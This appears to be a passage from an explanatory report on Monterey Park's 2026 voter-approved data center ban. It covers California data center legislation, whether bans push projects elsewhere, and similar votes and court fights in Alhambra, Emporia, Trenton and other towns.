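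The original bill's ban on diesel backup generators would have forced HMC StratCap to redesign its project, but the ban apparently did not last. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 978 (Pérez)* (2026) summarizes the March 23 version of the bill and does not mention diesel. That version required a skilled workforce for construction and a special electricity rate for data centers that needed at least 75 MW. The 49.9 MW Saturn Street project would have been too small for the special rate.

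SB 978 passed two policy committees. The appropriations committee took it up on April 20, the same day Monterey Park's council passed its ban. According to CalMatters' *SB 978* (2026), the bill was still in committee after a hearing on May 14, and it went no further before the session ended in August.

Other bills did better. Bisnow's *Newsom Issues Split Decision On California Data Center Bills* reported that in 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill to study whether data centers raise electricity prices and vetoed another data center bill. CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) reported that he signed seven bills in September 2026, and linked his greater willingness to regulate to a growing public backlash. The new laws require data centers to disclose their water use, pay for grid upgrades and go through more environmental review, according to Maxwell's *Newsom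 Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (2026).

Legislators had sent him these five, among others:

- **SB 886 and AB 2383** set up separate electricity rates for data centers, so that other customers do not pay their costs. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described the two bills as a late compromise, with Newsom's participation, that avoided a statewide moratorium.
- **SB 887** stops data centers from using categorical exemptions, which let some types of projects skip CEQA review. It also offers a faster process to projects that meet certain standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 887 (Padilla)* (2026).
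- **AB 2469 and AB 2619** deal with water. GovTech reported that the first makes developers disclose how much water a new data center is likely to use, and the second covers reporting by existing ones.

The Senate passed SB 886 by 28 to 10 and the Assembly passed it by 49 to 7, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's lead author.

These laws would have changed little on Saturn Street. The city had not used an exemption, so SB 887 would not have required a longer study than the one the city did. The consultants had already estimated the water use. The new electricity rates are for customers connected at transmission level, and whether a 66-kilovolt connection counted would have depended on the detailed rules. None of the five laws deals with noise, diesel exhaust or the distance to homes.

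Lo was right that electricity costs are a matter for the state. But the legislature left the neighborhood problems to cities, so Monterey Park would have had to solve them itself in any case.

### Does a local ban just move data centers elsewhere?

Vernon, an industrial city seven or eight miles west of Saturn Park, has welcomed data centers. It has its own electric utility, whose lower prices attract developers. CoStar News reported that Prime Data Centers had leased all of a 50 MW building there before finishing construction, and that the Goodman Group of Sydney had broken ground on a 50 MW campus. Each is about the size of the Saturn Street project.

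Monterey Park did not cause this, since both projects were underway by early April, before any ban had passed. HMC StratCap's parent company invested in Sydney, not Vernon. But the companies that might have rented space on Saturn Street presumably still need it, and some will probably find it in Vernon.

Moving the data center to Vernon would ease most of the objections. Noise and exhaust do less harm in an industrial district than beside houses. Union members from the Los Angeles area could work on either site. Monterey Park would lose the tax revenue and Vernon would gain it, which is fair if Vernon also takes the burdens.

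But some of the burdens would fall outside Vernon. The city has only about 200 residents, and crowded neighborhoods in Maywood and Huntington Park begin at its border. People there would breathe some of the exhaust without benefiting from the tax revenue or having a vote in Vernon's elections. Montebello residents were in a similar position with the Saturn Street project.

The tradeoff is different if data centers leave the state. Mehdi Paryavi, who advises governments and companies on data centers, told Christopher that for investors "California is not on the map" because of its costs, delays and limited power. A local ban adds only a little to those problems. *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback* (St. John, 2026) also linked California's slower growth to its high electricity prices.

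Building the data center in another state could be worse for the climate. Average US electricity produces about twice as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as the city's consultants assumed for Edison's, and carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Residents who opposed the project because of its greenhouse gases therefore had a weaker case for a local ban than those who opposed it because of noise.

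The best reply to the displacement argument is that a city is responsible for its own land. Monterey Park's council had no power to choose a better site in Vernon or Texas, but it could decide that this one was too close to homes. A citywide ban goes further, since it also rules out sites that might be suitable.

The reply also gets weaker as more cities use it. In a July 2026 poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, 73 percent of respondents did not want data centers in their communities, according to Golden State's *Regulate data centers?* (2026). If every city followed its voters, developers would end up building in places with few voters, like Vernon, whether or not these were the best sites.

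## Was Monterey Park the first, and have other places followed?

Monterey Park appears to have been the first US city to ban data centers by public vote. Other places had already paused them, banned them without a public vote, or voted on how their city could finance them. On November 3, 2026, voters approved five more full bans and twelve partial ones. Monterey Park influenced its neighbors, including Alhambra. In Ohio and Kansas, where most of the other bans passed, residents were mainly reacting to projects in their own towns, and some had started their efforts before Monterey Park voted.

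### What was new about the vote

Monterey Park's June ballot measure was not the first ban on data centers. The city's own council had banned them in April, and World Ecology reported before the election that Alhambra had also done so through its zoning. St. Charles, Missouri, had adopted a one-year moratorium even earlier, in August 2025. Some reports overstated how new the ban was. The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026) described the city as the first in the nation to officially ban data centers, and Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, called the ban California's first.

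The Los Angeles Times article in Governing made a narrower claim, that Monterey Park was the first city to ban data centers by public vote. That claim has held up. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only one completed vote, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and it did not ban data centers. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote before the city could create large tax incremental districts, which use the growth in an area's property taxes to pay for developing it. The developer Vantage planned a $15 billion campus there for OpenAI and Oracle that would need about 3.5 gigawatts, 70 times the demand of the Saturn Street project (Ballotpedia, 2026).

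Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted six local votes on data centers in 2026 before November 3, and voters favored limits in all six. None of the six was reported to be a citywide ban earlier than Monterey Park's. National trackers can miss votes in very small places, so an earlier ban could still turn up. It is therefore safest to call Monterey Park the first US city known to have banned data centers throughout its territory by public vote.

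The Los Angeles Times also called the ban the most permanent in any jurisdiction, because only another public vote could reverse it. That was true for at most five months, because Alhambra's voters gave their city's ban the same protection in November, as did voters in Ohio cities that wrote bans into their charters.

### Alhambra

Alhambra, next door to Monterey Park, is the closest comparison. Its council voted 5–0 on July 27 to put a ban on the November ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026), a blog post that summarizes city and court documents. LAist's *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot* reported that the council had already prohibited data centers in office and industrial zones and that the measure would extend the ban to the whole city.

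| | Monterey Park's Measure NDC | Alhambra's Measure DB |
|---|---|---|
| Election | June 2, 2026 | November 3, 2026 |
| What it changes | The general plan | The municipal code |
| Reasons given in the ballot question | Air, drinking water, health, utility rates | None |
| Server rooms incidental to another use | No exemption | Exempt |
| Who can undo it | Voters | Voters |

Alhambra's ballot question was much more neutral. It asked whether to adopt an ordinance "affirming the Council adopted ban" and prohibiting data centers in all zones (Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk, 2026). The question included the council's position but no promises of cleaner air or lower bills.

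Alhambra also had a hotel tax on the same ballot. The tax question opened with a list of city services and contained the phrase "until ended by voters". Alhambra's officials left that sales pitch out of the question on the ban. Monterey Park's question had the same features as Alhambra's tax question, which supports the guess that the city adapted it from a tax measure.

Alhambra's exemption for server rooms is another improvement. Voters approved it, whereas Monterey Park's exemption is only in the council's ordinances, so the ban should not affect a hospital in Alhambra. It might affect a telephone exchange, because Alhambra's definition covers facilities used mainly for "transmitting" data as well as storing it. Federal law would probably protect the exchange in either city.

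Alhambra got much the same protection as Monterey Park without changing its general plan, because its voters adopted the ordinance themselves. In its ballot argument, the council said the purpose was to prevent anyone from changing the ban "without the consent of Alhambra voters".

Alhambra's voters approved the measure, according to *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), an article by a political scientist. National coverage of the election did not include the city's vote count.

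### Emporia: a vote that may not count

Residents of Emporia, Kansas, a city of 25,000, learned about a data center project there on June 2, the day Monterey Park voted. Emporia voted the next day to annex 1,000 acres for it, according to Kansas Press Association's *As data center debate heats up this Kansas town* (2026). Residents wanted to know how long officials had known about the plan. One of them, Jay Vehige, paid the city $1,740 to search its records and was still waiting for answers at the end of August.

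Opponents turned to a Kansas law, K.S.A. 12-3013, that lets residents propose a city ordinance by petition. *Can Kansas voters block data centers?* (O'Shea Becker, 2026) reported that people across the state were using it against data centers. The Emporia petition, filed on July 14, would ban any data center with a peak demand above 10 MW or water use above 100,000 gallons a day. The Saturn Street project would have drawn five times the power limit but used only a third of the water limit.

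Emporia asked the Lyon County District Court whether the petition was lawful. Kansas residents can use a petition to make new policy, which is a legislative act, but not to decide administrative matters, which carry out existing policy. The city argued that the ban was administrative.

On August 20, the court ordered the city to hold the vote in November and suspended "any legal effect" of the ordinance until the case ended, whatever the result. The city described the order in an August 26 resolution, which Bot Mutiny summarized.

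The ban must have passed, because Bonatesta found only one place in the country, in North Dakota, where voters sided with data centers on November 3. But by early December there were no reports of a final ruling. If the city wins, the vote will have no legal force.

Monterey Park did not face this problem, because its own council put the measure on the ballot and had no reason to fight it in court.

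Elsewhere in Kansas, judges have cleared the way for votes. A Franklin County judge ruled on October 20 that Ottawa voters could decide on a ten-year ban (O'Shea Becker, 2026, *Ottawa residents win case against city*). In Johnson County, a judge's ruling on the nature of a petition opened the way for a vote in Edgerton (Ledonne, 2026, *Edgerton to decide on approving citizen petition*). Neither ruling binds the judge in Emporia, because both came from trial courts in other counties.

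Edgerton is small enough that its petition needed only 73 signatures. Gaug (2026), in *Should this small Johnson County town ban data centers?*, reported that the council voted 3–0 on November 12 to hold the election in March, and that state law would keep the ban in place for at least ten years. Monterey Park's ban has no end date.

### Trenton: 128 signatures or 820?

Ohio's constitution lets residents propose changes to a city's charter, its basic law, if enough of them sign a petition. In Trenton, a small city in Butler County, the dispute was about how many signatures were required.

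Residents of Trenton, Ohio, filed a petition on July 8 to prohibit the construction of data centers, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio in *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026). Election officials found 336 valid signatures. The petition needed signatures from 10 percent of "electors". The city council took this to mean all 8,197 registered voters, so it said the residents needed 820 signatures and refused to hold an election. The residents said the 10 percent applied to the 1,277 people who had voted in the last city election, so they needed 128.

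All seven justices agreed with the residents. The court had decided the same question in 1996 and saw no reason to change its mind. Trenton Data Center Campus, which was already building a data center in the city, joined the case on the council's side, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the council.

The September 1 ruling required an election between 60 and 120 days after the council acted. The court did not order the city to use the November 2026 ballot, because that was a state election, not a municipal one. But WCPO (2026) reported that the county prosecutor, Mike Gmoser, told the council in a letter that it could still use that ballot if it acted that night or on Friday. WVXU's *Proposed Trenton data center ban will be on Nov. 3 ballot* (2026) reported that the council acted on September 3 to put the ban on the November ballot. That was 61 days before the election,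 so Friday was the last possible day.

The measure covers data centers above 25 MW. It must have passed too, by the same reasoning as in Emporia. The council cannot repeal it on its own because only voters can amend the charter.

It may still have come too late. The company was building a 250 MW data center on 141 acres of former farmland, according to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026). The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled only on the signatures, not on whether the ban could stop a project under construction. If the company has its permits, it may have a vested right to finish, which HMC StratCap never had in Monterey Park. Monterey Park's opponents were therefore much better placed than Trenton's, even though Trenton's voters could get a measure on the ballot more easily.

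In other places, residents never got a vote. According to Ballotpedia, a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled in March that a tax incentive for a data center was not subject to a referendum. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data center rules rather than send them to voters, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass them again at the next meeting.

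### El Segundo: no vote at all

Residents can also stop a data center without an election. In El Segundo, on the coast southwest of Los Angeles, a company called Eight Form wanted to replace a Hyatt Place hotel with a five-story, 50 MW data center of 230,780 square feet. Its power demand was about the same as that of the Saturn Street project, and its building was slightly smaller.

Residents objected to the noise, the water and electricity use, and the location. At a planning commission meeting on July 9, the managing partner, Arjun Shokeen, said he had "heard the community loud and clear" and withdrew the application (Oladimeji, 2026, *Developer Withdraws Proposal To Convert El Segundo Hotel Into Data Center*).

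HMC StratCap also withdrew before any election, so El Segundo's residents got the same immediate result as Monterey Park's, but the withdrawal does not prevent another developer from applying.

### The votes of November 3

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quoted a CNBC report that 41 local measures in ten states "would place restrictions on the construction of data centers". The total matches Bonatesta's count for Ballotpedia and probably came from it, but only 28 of the measures would have restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them. The other 13 asked voters to approve or support data centers.

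| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | All passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | All passed |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | All passed |
| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Both passed |
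| Approval for a particular site or deal | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | All failed |
| Non-binding statement in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | All failed |

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Bonatesta classifies both bans on large data centers and broader bans with a few exceptions as partial, so counts of "outright" bans vary. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed five outright bans in Ohio alone, compared with Bonatesta's three.

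Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstated the results by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, had banned data centers or halted all planned ones. Nine of the measures were advisory, and one in Perry, Ohio, only requires developers to offer financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

Harwood, a town of about 800, rejected a proposal for extra review of industrial developments, including data centers, so its vote was not a straightforward one for or against data centers either. A data center project was already underway there, and local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue and growth. Monterey Park, by contrast, voted after the developer had left and its promised $5 million a year was no longer available.

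The restrictions won by an average of 49 percentage points, according to the Kansas Press Association article. Monterey Park's margin in June was about 77 points. But its voters had no project left to lose, so the larger margin does not prove that they disliked data centers more than people in other towns did.

Places that vote on data centers are unusual, because someone has to care enough to start a petition or persuade a council. But polls suggest that opposition extends well beyond them. Inland News Today's *Data centers were on the ballot across the nation. They got crushed* (2026) cited exit polls in which about 76 percent of voters said they would oppose new data centers in their communities.

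Mandan, North Dakota, was also due to vote on a ban in December, and Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on bonds for two data center projects.

### How much did Monterey Park cause?

The evidence that Monterey Park influenced other places is strongest in the San Gabriel Valley. World Ecology wrote that other cities there "followed Monterey Park's lead" when Baldwin Park, Montebello and El Monte passed moratoriums in the spring. The same people were often involved. SGV Progressive Action, which had spread the news about Saturn Street, went on to fight a project in the City of Industry.

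One of its organizers, Andrew Yip, told Alhambra's council that the name NDC had confused people who wanted to vote for the ban. He suggested calling the new measure BAN, according to LAist. It was named Measure DB instead, but his advice shows that activists were treating Monterey Park's campaign as a model to copy and improve.

Local officials elsewhere have also studied the case. Caltech devoted part of a workshop for local leaders to Monterey Park, which is evidence of interest, though officials who attended could still decide against a ban. Governing reported that four of Monterey Park's neighbors, Industry, Santa Fe Springs, Vernon and Commerce, were instead trying to attract data centers with faster permits and tax incentives.

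There is little sign that people outside California copied Monterey Park. Hrag Balian said the city's organizers themselves took inspiration from protests in Virginia and Pennsylvania, according to e-mc2.gr's *Rage against the machine*, a copy of a Guardian article. Resilience's *The ripple effects of organizing against data centers* (2026) reports that he and his wife, Emily Chu, first heard of the Saturn Street project in November 2025 through a group chat that monitored immigration raids.

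By then, data centers had become an election issue. Fortune (2025) reported after that month's elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia that critics had "the upper hand at the ballot box". It cited a September poll in which only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. Mahoney traced the national movement mainly to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

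Several petition drives were also well underway before Monterey Park's election in June. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a rezoning for data centers submitted 24,053 signatures on March 19. Opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, submitted theirs the next day, and voters there rejected all four rezonings in November. Neither group could have been responding to the election, though both could have heard about the council's decision in February.

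Towns in Ohio and Kansas seem to have taken the texts of their bans from campaigns in their own states. The wording is perhaps the best evidence. On March 26, Ohio's attorney general cleared a petition for a statewide ban on data centers above 25 MW, and measures in the Ohio towns of Trenton, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury used the same limit. In Kansas, Emporia and Edgerton both used limits of 10 MW and 100,000 gallons of water a day. Monterey Park's measure has no size limit.

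More than half of the November measures came from citizens' petitions, according to Mahoney, while Monterey Park's came from its council. Many of the petitioners were fighting officials who wanted a data center, so they could not have followed Monterey Park's example of going through the council.

The June result probably encouraged some campaigns, since it got national coverage and showed that a ban could win easily. But most of the November votes would likely have happened without it. Alhambra's is the main exception, though its council had banned data centers before Monterey Park's voters did.

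### Could a state or Congress override the bans?

States can usually override their cities on land use, and at least one has done so for data centers. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, stops cities and counties from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centers that the state has certified. A similar law in California could cancel both Monterey Park's and Alhambra's bans without another local vote.

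By early December 2026, there were no reports that California was considering one. The laws it passed that year added rules for data centers. Politicians in other states also had reason to be careful after November. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race after attacking tax breaks for data centers, and she promised a law to protect residents from them.

President Donald Trump has defended the industry, and the Kansas Press Association article quotes him suggesting that opponents want their communities to be "backwards and poor". There were no reports of a federal law or order that would cancel local bans.

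In September the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make states consider requiring data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need but would not regulate where cities allow them. The Senate version failed partly because some members thought it was too weak, and scholars at the Brookings Institution expect the new Congress to try again with mandatory rules.
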